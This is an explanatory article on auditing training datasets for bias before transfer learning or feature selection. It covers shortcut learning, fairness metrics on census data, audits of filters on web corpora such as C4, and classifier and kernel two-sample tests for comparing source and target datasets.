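# Detecting biased training datasets before transfer learning and feature selection

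## What dataset bias is and how it reaches a model

Dataset bias is a systematic mismatch between a dataset and the population or conditions in which a machine-learning model will be used. The model learns from labeled examples, such as photographs of skin lesions labeled by whether each lesion was cancer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions agree with the labels. The model can learn any pattern that helps it predict the labels, including patterns that don't hold outside the dataset.

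Dataset bias becomes a bigger problem when developers reuse results from one dataset in work on another, as they do in two common techniques, transfer learning and feature selection. In transfer learning, they train a model on a source dataset and then adapt it to a different task, usually with a smaller target dataset. In feature selection, they use a dataset to decide which input variables a model may use. In both cases, a flaw in the first dataset can reach a later model even if the target data don't have that flaw.

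Dataset bias is systematic, unlike random noise. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for a dataset-checking toolkit, explains that bias keeps pushing a model's decisions in the same direction, whereas noise averages out in a large dataset. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, point out that even a "perfect" model, with no errors on its training data, would reflect dataset bias. They distinguish this from algorithmic bias, the errors that an imperfect model adds. Saenko, in *Is My Dataset Biased?*, argues that every dataset is biased in some way because no finite collection can include all the variation in the world. An auditor therefore has to ask which mismatches matter for the intended use.

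### Four forms of bias

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lists six sources of harm from models. Three are in the data: too few examples of some part of the population, poor measurement, and bias already present in the world the data describes. Spurious correlation, which the paper does not list separately, is a fourth source in the data.

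Under-representation means that a dataset has too few examples of something the model will be used on. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used training set of 1.2 million labelled images, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India than in those from North America and Western Europe. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* also notes that many freely accessible databases of skin images consist largely of images of lighter skin.

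An attribute is a recorded property of an example other than its label. A spurious correlation is an association between an attribute and the label that holds in the dataset but not where the model will be used. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a model can score well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to explain shortcuts, in which a model detects such an attribute in its input and uses it instead of the intended signal.

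Labels can also be wrong, or they can record a proxy for the variable that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examines a commercial program that health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The program predicted the cost of care instead of illness. Because access to care was unequal, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Labelling errors become a bias when they are more common for some groups than for others. Jones and Glocker give the example of software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports more accurately in one language than in another.

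The last form is past inequity that the data record accurately. In 2018, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives. A set of chief executive photos in which 5% showed women would have been an accurate sample, but an image search built on it would still have repeated a pattern that many people do not want repeated. Comparing the data with the world cannot reveal this form of bias because the two agree, so someone has to decide which conditions the model should reflect.

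Different forms of bias need different remedies. In a hypothetical example from Suresh and Guttag, an engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and reduces the errors by collecting more images of women. A colleague whose hiring model underrates women also collects more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve. Its labels are human ratings, and more ratings from the same process have the same skew.

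### Dataset bias and social bias

Much confusion comes from the word "bias". Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, analysed 6,520 articles by topic and found two main conceptions of bias, one technical and one concerned with social and ethical consequences. In some articles, bias is a statistical parameter to tune.

Social bias, a skew that concerns groups of people, and dataset bias can each occur without the other. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) continues work that Torralba and Efros began in 2011 by training models to name the dataset an image came from. It gives the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but represents the world extremely badly. The cost-predicting health program had both problems. The pictures of chief executives have a social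 skew but no sampling error.

An auditor who checked only age, sex and ethnicity would pass a dataset in which all the cancer images came from one camera. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) audited three kinds of medical data and found that attributes unrelated to the patient, such as how and where staff collected the data, were often the greatest concern.

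### How bias travels through learned weights

Transfer learning became routine in computer vision after 2012, when researchers found that what a neural network had learned from ImageNet was useful for other visual tasks. For example, a hospital with a few hundred images can rarely train an accurate model from scratch, but it can start from one already trained on a million.

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The list of numbers that reaches the last layer is the network's representation of the input, which the last layer turns into a prediction. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to adapt a trained network, called the source model, to a new task. In fixed-feature transfer, developers retrain only the last layer and freeze the rest. This amounts to training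 a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. In full fine-tuning, training starts from the source model's weights and may change all of them.

Fixed-feature transfer is the clearest example of how dataset bias reaches a model. The new last layer can only recombine what the frozen layers compute. If those layers learned from the source dataset to detect grass and ignore the animal's shape, retraining the last layer cannot recover the shape. Full fine-tuning can in principle repair this, but it can also leave in place a dependence that the target data never expose. Salman and colleagues observed that a source model's bias can persist after adaptation with either method, and they call this "bias transfer".

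A model's representations can contain information that its developers did not intend to include. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) covers ten publicly available pathology models, which are large networks that other developers adapt to their own tasks involving tissue images. The medical center an image came from could be predicted from the models' representations more reliably than the tissue source or the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, the errors came from confusion with images of other classes from the same center.

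### How bias travels through the list of features

Feature selection is best known from tabular data, where each example is a row of named variables such as age, blood pressure and test results. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) defines it as picking a subset of the original features, for example to save computation, while keeping predictions competitive. The methods fall into three families.

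Filter methods score features before model training. The score may be a feature's correlation with the label, or the mutual information between the two, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Wrapper methods train a model on each of several candidate subsets of features and keep the subset that predicts best. Stepwise selection, which adds or removes one feature at a time, is a wrapper method. Embedded methods select features during training. The best-known example, LASSO, penalizes the size of a model's coefficients, which drives some of them to exactly zero and removes those features from the model.

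All three are widely used. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models that predict surgical outcomes, counted 92 studies that reported feature selection. Half used wrappers, about a third filters and a quarter embedded methods, with some overlap. The review separately groups methods that rank features by their importance in an already trained model and cut the list at a threshold. According to a comparison in *KGroups* (2026), filters need the least computation and tend to give the worst predictions, but the features they choose suit other models best. Wrappers need the most computation and tend to give the best predictions, but their features suit other models least. Ebiele and colleagues add that filters sometimes perform best anyway, and that nobody can reliably predict which family will do best on a given problem.

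All these families of selection methods favor variables associated with the label in the source dataset, whatever the reason for the association. Drenkow and colleagues mention that clinical sites can differ in the tests they order, so test variables partly indicate the site. Suppose one site orders a certain test for everybody and also sees the sickest patients. In the pooled data, having had the test then predicts illness, and a selection method may keep that variable and discard a weaker but genuine sign of disease.

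A team that takes over the finished list inherits this choice even if it trains its own model from scratch on sound data. Training can correct the weight of a variable that should not have been on the list, but it cannot restore a variable that was left out.

### An invented dataset from two clinics

An invented dataset contains 10,000 images of skin lesions, one per patient. Clinic A supplied 8,000 of the images, of which 10% are malignant, and clinic B supplied 2,000, of which 60% are malignant. Among the patients the model will serve, 80% still come from clinic A and 20% from clinic B, but 20% of lesions are malignant at each clinic. A crude shortcut would be to label every image from clinic B malignant.

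| | Invented dataset | Population to be served, per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant at clinic A | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 1,600 of 8,000 (20%) |
| Malignant at clinic B | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |
| Malignant overall | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) |
| Cancers the rule finds | 1,200 of 2,000 (60%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |
| False alarms | 800 | 1,600 |

In the dataset, the rule finds 60% of the cancers without using any information about the lesion. In the population it finds 20%, the same as flagging a fifth of the patients at random. The overall rate of malignancy is the same in both columns, so checking that rate alone would not reveal the bias.

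A model may be able to learn this rule from lighting, camera or image processing alone, without being given the clinic's name. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) warn in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* that skin-cancer classifiers can base their predictions on artefacts in the images. Drenkow and colleagues identified image size and year as the most likely shortcuts in a large public collection of images of real skin lesions, because both can indicate the camera or the clinic.

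### Why the usual test misses it

Developers normally set aside a random part of their dataset, train on the rest, and report how well the model does on the part they set aside. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut. If the developer in the invented example held back 2,000 images, about 400 would come from clinic B, about 60% of those would be malignant, and the worthless rule would again find some 60% of the cancers. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that as long as the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, developers cannot tell from the score whether the model has learned a shortcut or the intended rule.

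Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a real case very close to the invented one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Sorting the pooled cases by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

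A neural network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on held-back images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the first two. Information about the hospital is no help when all the images come from one, and the first network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the Clinical Center.

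Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model performed about as well on data from Indiana as on test data from the training hospitals. A tenfold difference in rates raised the score at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical training set from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, with positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and negative ones from a single American hospital. Their models did well on held-back images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Testing on outside data is therefore better, but it can still miss a shortcut that happens to work at the new hospitals too.

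### What a check before training can and cannot settle

Testing at outside hospitals also comes late, after the model has been trained, and every new model needs its own test. An audit of the data avoids both problems. Drenkow and colleagues note that their audit runs once for each combination of dataset and task, however many models follow. This saves the most work for a source dataset, because teams that never see the original data may reuse weights or feature lists derived from it. An early audit can also change what data the developers collect.

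Its results are hypotheses, however, because an attribute that is associated with the label and easy to detect in the image may reflect either a flaw in how the data were collected or a real medical sign. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to experts in the field.

The data also do not determine what a model will learn from them. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image, could not have relied on position in this way. An audit of the pictures would have flagged position for both networks, so finding out which rule a network had learned would require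 testing it after training.

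## Choosing the reference population and counting what the data contains

An audit starts with a written statement of whom or what the model will serve, because auditors need a reference population to judge whether a dataset is representative. Natale (2024) notes that ISO/IEC 5259-2, an international standard on data quality for machine learning, defines representativeness relative to the population the AI system is intended for. The statement should cover conditions as well as people, such as which clinics and cameras will supply the images. It's best written before any counting, since an auditor who has seen the counts can choose a reference population that makes the dataset look representative.

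### Four possible references

Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 images in the invented skin-lesion dataset come from patients over 70. Whether 15% is too few depends on the reference population. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Reference | Share over 70 | Verdict on a dataset with 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Census of the region | 12% | Slightly too many |
| Logs of images the clinics sent to an earlier model | 25% | Too few |
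| Register of patients with skin cancer | 45% | Far too few |
| Equal shares for three age bands | 33% | Too few |

A census suits a service meant for everyone, including people who don't use it yet. Census figures are public and often cover several attributes at once. But they go out of date, and people who have a mole checked are not a cross-section of the region's population.

A patient register is closer to the people who need the service, but it contains only people a doctor has diagnosed, so it undercounts groups with poor access to care. A dataset that matches the register will undercount the same groups.

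Deployment logs show the inputs a model receives, including blurred photographs and images from old cameras, which no census covers. The logs don't exist before the first deployment, and they leave out people who didn't use the system.

The purpose of equal shares is to measure each group about equally well. They don't describe an actual population, so they are more useful for a test set than for estimating overall performance. For the invented model, a sensible plan would be to use the logs as the main reference, the census to see who is missing from the logs, and equal shares for the test set.

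The same choice arises when an auditor compares outcomes. *Pre-training Bias Metrics*, Amazon Web Services' documentation for the bias-measuring tool SageMaker Clarify, gives the example of hiring from two age groups. Fairness could mean hiring equal numbers from each group, hiring in proportion to each group's number of applicants, or hiring in proportion to its number of qualified applicants.

Whether a web text dataset is biased can depend on the reference population. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimates that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages in C4, a collection of English web pages for training language models. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a poor guide to where an author lives, but a gap this large makes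 C4 a bad sample of the world's English speakers. It could still be a fair sample of the pages on the English-language web.

### The common counts

*Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European standards body ETSI, applies its metrics to a well-known dataset drawn from the 1994 US census database. Researchers use this dataset to train models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its training portion has 32,561 records. Of the 21,790 men, 6,662 earn more than $50,000, as do 1,179 of the 10,771 women.

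In the formulas below, n_a and n_d are the numbers of examples in groups a (here men) and d (women). Of these, n_a(1) and n_d(1) have the positive label, here a high income. p is a group's share of the dataset, and q is its share of the reference population.

| Count | Formula | Result for the census data |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | (n_a − n_d) / (n_a + n_d) | 0.34 |
| Difference in positive-label rates | n_a(1)/n_a − n_d(1)/n_d | 19.6 percentage points |
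| Ratio of positive-label rates | (n_d(1)/n_d) / (n_a(1)/n_a) | 0.36 |
| Total variation distance from the reference | half the sum of \|p − q\| over all groups | 0.17 against equal shares |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference | sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all groups | 0.08 bits against equal shares |

Amazon Web Services uses "class imbalance" to mean an imbalance between groups of people, but elsewhere in machine learning the term usually means an imbalance between labels. The census data have both kinds of imbalance, since only 24% of the records carry the high-income label.

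A total variation distance of 0.17 means that 17% of the records would have to change from men to women to match the reference. If the reference were a workforce that was 45% women, the figure would fall to 12%. Kullback–Leibler divergence is harder to interpret, and it becomes infinite if the dataset contains a group that is absent from the reference.

The ratio depends on which label the auditor calls positive. If low income is the positive label, the rates are 69% for men and 89% for women, and the ratio of the smaller to the larger is 0.78 instead of 0.36. The difference between the rates is 19.6 points either way, so it makes sense to report both the ratio and the difference, along with the underlying counts.

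Clarify offers eight metrics, some of which overlap. One measures class imbalance, and the other seven compare the labels of two groups. For a yes-or-no label, three of those seven (the difference in positive-label rates, total variation distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) always have the same magnitude.

Conditional demographic disparity, another of the eight, builds on demographic disparity, which is a group's share of the negative labels minus its share of the positive ones. Women have 38.8% of the low-income labels and 15.0% of the high-income labels, so their disparity is 0.24. The conditional version computes this within each subgroup, such as an occupation, and averages the results, weighted by subgroup size. If the average across occupations is close to zero, most of the gap comes from men and women having different occupations. The gap still isn't harmless, because unequal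 access to well-paid occupations may be part of the problem.

Counts for single attributes can look right even when a combination of attributes is missing. In the invented dataset, half the patients could be women and a fifth of all patients could come from clinic B, with no women among the clinic B patients. An auditor can catch this by cross-tabulating the attributes and comparing each cell with its expected count, which is the size of the dataset times that combination's share of the reference population.

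Combining attributes quickly produces small groups. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, and adding ten occupations makes 400, with an average of 81 census records in each. ETSI combined age, race, sex and country in the census data to see how easily someone could identify a person, and the smallest group had one member. Nobody can check every combination, so the auditor should list in advance the ones that matter for the intended use.

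These tables need a separate row for missing values. ETSI calculates that the census data are 99.1% complete, but that figure is an average over 14 columns, and 1,843 people have no recorded occupation. If values are missing more often for one group, dropping incomplete records will change the dataset's composition.

### ETSI's 18 metrics and their thresholds

Nine of ETSI's 18 metrics concern the condition of the data: completeness, accuracy, precision, reliability, consistency, integrity, uniqueness, redundancy and label quality. Timeliness, availability, lineage and traceability cover whether users can get the data when needed and find out where the data came from. Anonymity and confidentiality cover privacy. The last three, coverage, measurement bias and representation bias, relate most directly to dataset bias.

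*18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) sorts the metrics into four groups, one of which is fairness. ETSI's report has no fairness group. Its closest equivalent is an "ethical/social" category in a summary table, which gives bias and anonymity as examples.

ETSI gives few warning thresholds. For representation bias, it takes the ratio of favorable-outcome rates between a protected group and a reference group, and treats a value below 0.8 as possible evidence of bias. The census result of 0.36 is far below that. For anonymity, it suggests, as an example, a maximum risk of 0.05 of identifying someone, which requires at least 20 people with each combination of identifying attributes.

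The metric called representation bias compares outcome rates between groups, not the groups' sizes. A dataset of 10,000 men and ten women would get a perfect score of 1 if the same fraction of each had high incomes. Coverage also ignores group sizes, because ETSI computes it as the share of expected categories that appear at all. The census data score 100% for race because all five categories occur, and they would score the same with one person in each of four categories and everyone else in the fifth. An auditor using just these two metrics would not learn that only a third of the census records are women's.

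The label-quality score of 100% is also weaker than it looks, because it is based on only 153 people, or 0.5% of the records. ETSI checked whether people with capital gains above $50,000 had the high-income label, and all of them did.

### When the gap is accurate

A ratio of 0.36 could come from well-collected data, because American men may really have been almost three times as likely as women to earn over $50,000 in 1994. An auditor would check this by comparing the two rates with income statistics from another source for the same year and population. A mismatch would point to a fault in the sampling or the labels. ETSI acknowledges that checking individual incomes would take something like tax records, which public datasets rarely include.

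If the rates do match, the gap accurately reflects past inequity, and whether it matters depends on how the data is used. A historian estimating incomes in 1994 would want to keep the gap. A lender or employer who trained a model on the same records could treat women in 2026 according to what women earned in 1994. Removing the sex column may not help, because occupation and marital status can act as proxies for it.

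The 0.8 threshold cannot settle this, and it can also wrongly flag real differences that the model needs to learn. Breast cancer is much rarer in men than in women, so an accurate dataset of patients would fail the test by a wide margin.

### Why small groups need absolute numbers

Even a dataset that matches its reference perfectly may contain too few examples of a small group to show how well a model works for it. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that a model catches. If it catches 32 of the 40 malignant lesions in some group, its measured sensitivity is 80%. The usual approximate 95% interval around a measured share p from n cases is

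p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 40, the margin of error is 0.124, or about 12 percentage points either way. The true sensitivity could plausibly be almost 90% or only 70%, which might be unacceptable.

In the invented dataset, a group that supplied 2% of the images would have 200 images and, at the overall malignancy rate of 20%, 40 malignant cases. If the developers set aside a fifth of the data for testing, eight of those cases would be in the test set, and the margin would grow to roughly 28 points. Reducing it to 5 points would require about 246 malignant cases, or about 1,230 test images from that group.

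The margin depends on the number of cases and hardly at all on the group's share of the dataset. An audit should therefore give the raw count for each group and each label, next to the percentages. When a count is too low, the remedy is to collect more cases from that group, even though this makes the dataset less like the population. The developers can then weight each group's results by its share of the population when they estimate overall performance.

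### Comparing the data before and after each filter

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. They remove duplicates, blurred images, short texts or offensive content, and any of these filters can change the composition of a dataset. To audit a filter, they need to keep the data, or a large random sample, from before and after it, with the same group labels on both. The effect on any group then follows from a simple formula:

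share after = share before × (fraction of the group kept / fraction of all data kept)

If a filter keeps 30% of all examples but only 20% of those from a group that made up 2% of the dataset, the group's share falls to 1.3%. Repeating the calculation for each filter shows which one reduced the group's share the most.

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues measured how much was lost when C4's builders removed every page containing any word on a blocklist of "bad" words. The list's compilers had meant it to keep such words out of a search engine's suggested queries. Applying it to C4 reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%, but removed 21% of the text, because the removed documents were much longer than average.

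Using a model to estimate each document's dialect, the researchers found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were in clusters that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual. The blocklist therefore caught much of what it was meant to catch, but it also removed a lot of harmless text.

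These dialect figures are rough because Dodge and colleagues used a dialect model that earlier research had trained on tweets, which differ from web pages, and didn't try to identify who wrote the pages. The figures are still useful for finding where the scarcity arose. After filtering, 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English. Working backwards with the formula gives about 0.11% before the blocklist, so most of the scarcity came from earlier steps. Dropping the blocklist, as Dodge and colleagues recommend, would not have fixed it. However, 0.07% of C4 is about 250,000 documents, enough for many kinds of analysis.

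Filters that use a model are harder to inspect than word lists. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited one such filter on DataComp's CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. The filter uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into representations developers can compare directly, to score how well each caption matches its image. It keeps the top 30% and discards about nine billion pairs.

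Hong and colleagues inferred people's characteristics from the images and captions, and found that the filter was more likely to exclude data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men. It also favored Western countries over non-Western ones. Some groups that were scarce in the unfiltered data lost a larger fraction of their data than common groups did, which the researchers call exclusion amplification. The filter kept data from stock-photo sites and British and American news sites at much higher rates than average.

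DataComp's developers chose this filter because it improved results on a set of benchmarks that included ImageNet. ImageNet overrepresents images from the United States, so a filter chosen partly for ImageNet accuracy could unintentionally favor Western images. Hong and colleagues didn't test that explanation in their audit.

Hong and colleagues cite two audits of text filters that found similar patterns. Gururangan and colleagues found that the quality filter for GPT-3's training data favored writing from larger schools and schools in wealthier and urban areas. Lucy and colleagues ran several language and quality filters on website creators' descriptions of themselves and found that removal rates varied by topic and region.

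### Tools for counting

Four tools compute many of these counts, but developers have stopped adding to at least one, and two others show no recent activity.

| Tool | What it computes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Clarify | Group imbalance and differences in labels between groups | A label column and a group column; for conditional disparity, also a subgroup column |
| REVISE | How an image dataset portrays objects, genders and places | Annotations of objects, gender and location |
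| Know Your Data | How often two properties occur together, compared with chance | Existing annotations, plus labels that Google's image-recognition service adds |
| DataEval | Evenness across an attribute, association with the label, and gaps in the data | Recorded attributes and labels for the first two; representations from a pretrained model for the third |

Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026 and plans no new features, according to Amazon Web Services' *Clarify availability change*. Amazon advises users to compute the metrics themselves with pandas and scikit-learn, two free Python libraries. Each metric takes only a few lines of code, so the closure is a small loss. Markovic reports that the group behind ETSI's metrics has built a newer, open-source tool that scores a dataset on all 18.

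*REVISE*, by Wang, Narayanan and Russakovsky, presents a tool designed to reveal problems such as stereotyped portrayals in images before anyone trains a model on them. The tool's code repository, princetonvisualai's *REVISE* (2020), has no recorded changes after August 2022. The repository for the Know Your Data website and its documentation, PAIR-code's *Know Your Data* (2021), is now a read-only archive, last changed in October 2022.

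Know Your Data is still a good model of how to count word pairs in image captions. It compares the number of times two words occur together with the number expected by chance, which is the product of their separate counts divided by the total number of captions. *A Dataset Exploration Case Study with Know Your Data* (Díaz and Denton, 2021) applied it to COCO Captions, which has more than 300,000 images with five captions each. "Attractive" occurred with words for men 12 times, against about 60 expected by chance, and with words for women 2.62 times as often as expected by chance.

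They also found that "old" and "running" rarely occurred together. The few matching images showed several locomotives but no older people. The low count might mean that the dataset has few pictures of older people, or that annotators tend not to mention age, and these faults need different remedies. Opening a sample of the images behind each count is the easiest way to catch such mistakes.

DataEval has the widest range of the four, and its documentation refers to future releases. Its diversity score runs from 0, when every example has the same value of an attribute, to 1, when examples are spread evenly over all the values, so it uses equal shares as the reference. The invented dataset scores only 0.47 for diversity of clinic, even though its 80:20 split matches that of the patients the model will serve. The score also doesn't reflect the real problem, the difference in malignancy rates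 between the clinics. DataEval's balance score, which measures association with the label, would detect this difference and is more useful for finding shortcuts.

DataEval's coverage check needs no recorded attributes. It converts each image into a representation and flags images with few near neighbors, which suggests that the dataset contains little else like them. In its adaptive mode, the user sets the percentage of images to flag, so some will always be flagged, however good the dataset is. The check also can't detect a condition that is missing altogether. If a dataset has no night-time images, there are none to flag, so that gap can only be found by comparing the dataset with the written description of where the model will work.

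## Testing whether a source dataset differs from the target data

Comparing counts only works for attributes that someone has recorded. An auditor with examples from both the source and target datasets can compare the images or texts directly through dataset classification, which means training a classifier to tell which dataset each example came from. If the classifier does better than chance, the datasets differ, and a model trained on the source may depend on patterns that the target lacks.

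### How the test works

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure. The auditor takes equal numbers of examples from the two datasets and labels each one with its origin, ignoring task labels such as "malignant". The auditor then shuffles the examples, splits them into a training part and a test part, and trains a classifier on the training part. Finally, the auditor measures the classifier's accuracy on the test part and calculates how often chance alone would produce a result that high.

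If a patient has several images, they should all go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the classifier can score well by recognizing patients. Examples that appear in both datasets cause the opposite problem by making the datasets look more alike. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) removed such duplicates before comparing seven collections of chatbot conversations, one of which contained another.

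When the datasets don't differ, the accuracy on n test examples approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), according to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023). One standard error is therefore

1 / (2√n)

With 1,000 balanced test examples, the standard error of accuracy under random guessing is 1.58 percentage points. An accuracy of 55% is 5 points above chance, or about 3.2 standard errors. Random guessing would give a result that high less than once in a thousand tests.

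This calculation shows how certain the difference is, but not how large. A common measure of size is the proxy A-distance:

2(1 − 2e)

Here e is the classifier's error rate. The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it never makes a mistake.

| Accuracy | Test examples | Standard errors above chance | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 55% | 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.20 |
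| 51% | 100,000 | 6.3 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 100 | 8.0 | 1.60 |

An accuracy of 51% on 100,000 examples is stronger evidence of a difference than 55% on 1,000, but the difference is only a fifth as large. An auditor with enough data will almost always find a significant difference between two real datasets, so the size of the difference matters more than its significance.

Half the proxy A-distance is also a minimum estimate of the total variation distance between the datasets. If the classifier is 55% accurate, this estimate is about 10%. The true distance may be higher because a better classifier might find more differences.

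### A small difference can still be harmful

The invented skin-lesion dataset has the same share of images from each clinic and the same overall malignancy rate as the population the model will serve, but the combinations of clinic and diagnosis occur at different rates. For example, malignant lesions from clinic B make up 12% of the dataset and 4% of the population. If the images are otherwise alike, a dataset classifier that could detect the clinic but not the disease would score 50%, and one that detected both perfectly would score at most 58%. The proxy A-distance would be at most 0.32, even though a model that relied on the clinic would do no better than guessing in the population.

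When two datasets mix the same sources in different proportions, a classifier mistakes many examples from one dataset for members of the other, even if it can easily tell the sources apart. Mansour and Heckel (2024) describe this limitation in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*.

If the target examples have labels, the auditor can run the test separately for each label. Clinic B supplied 60% of the malignant images in the invented dataset and would supply 20% of those in the population. Detecting the clinic is now enough to score 70%, which is a much clearer warning.

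### When to use a kernel test instead

The auditor can't use the same examples to train the classifier and to test it. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) explains that training on more examples improves the classifier but leaves fewer for testing, which makes a difference harder to detect. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that classifier tests are unsuitable for small datasets, and that counting right and wrong predictions makes the tests less sensitive.

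A kernel two-sample test avoids the split. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two examples are. The auditor averages this score over pairs within the source, pairs within the target, and pairs with one example from each. The usual statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

average within source + average within target − 2 × average across the two

A measure of the difference between the source and target datasets is close to zero if they follow the same distribution. To judge significance, the auditor randomly shuffles which samples are marked as source or target many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the original. This permutation test also works for the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart.

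A kernel test works better when the target dataset has only a few hundred examples, as a hospital's might, but the result depends heavily on the kernel. Comparing raw pixels reveals little about content, so an auditor would normally compare representations from a pretrained model, though these may omit the difference that matters. With thousands of examples, a classifier is usually more useful because its accuracy is easier to interpret than an average similarity, and the auditor can look at the examples it classifies most confidently.

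### What researchers found in photographs

Torralba and Efros (2011) ran the original experiment in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right for 39% of test images, against 8% by chance. When they repeated the test with only images of cars, cropped from five datasets, it was right for 61%, against 20% by chance. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

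These differences went along with worse results on new data. Models that detected whether a photograph contained a car scored 53.4% on average on the dataset they were trained on, and 27.5% on the others. According to Torralba and Efros, nobody can measure a dataset's bias in absolute terms, because that would require a sample of the whole visual world, which would be another dataset that could also be biased. An audit for transfer learning uses the target data as the reference, so the test's reliability depends on how closely those data match the conditions of use.

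Liu and He repeated the experiment on three much larger web collections: YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from across the web. Their network identified the right collection for 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% by chance. A network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, with unlimited time to browse the training images, averaged 45.4%.

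In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new classifier each time to find out what the network was using.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (chance is 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by another neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
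| Maps showing the type of object in each region | 69.8% |
| Computer-written captions | 63.8% (short), 66.1% (long) |
| Boxes around named objects | 61.9% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average color of the image | 48.5% |

The accuracies can't be added together because the versions contain overlapping information. An outline, for example, often reveals what the object is. The results for captions and object boxes are the best evidence of a difference in content, since these versions leave out most of the fine visual detail. YFCC had more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp had more products and graphics on plain backgrounds. YFCC's images were also darker on average, which explains part of the result for color.

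### The resolution objection

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these high accuracies come largely from image resolution and much less from content. The three collections contain images whose original sizes differ. Researchers resize them to the same dimensions before training, but shrinking a large photograph and enlarging a small one leave different traces in the pixels. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three classifiers, which scored 84–87% on the three collections. Most of the mistakes were on images whose original sizes were common in more than one collection.

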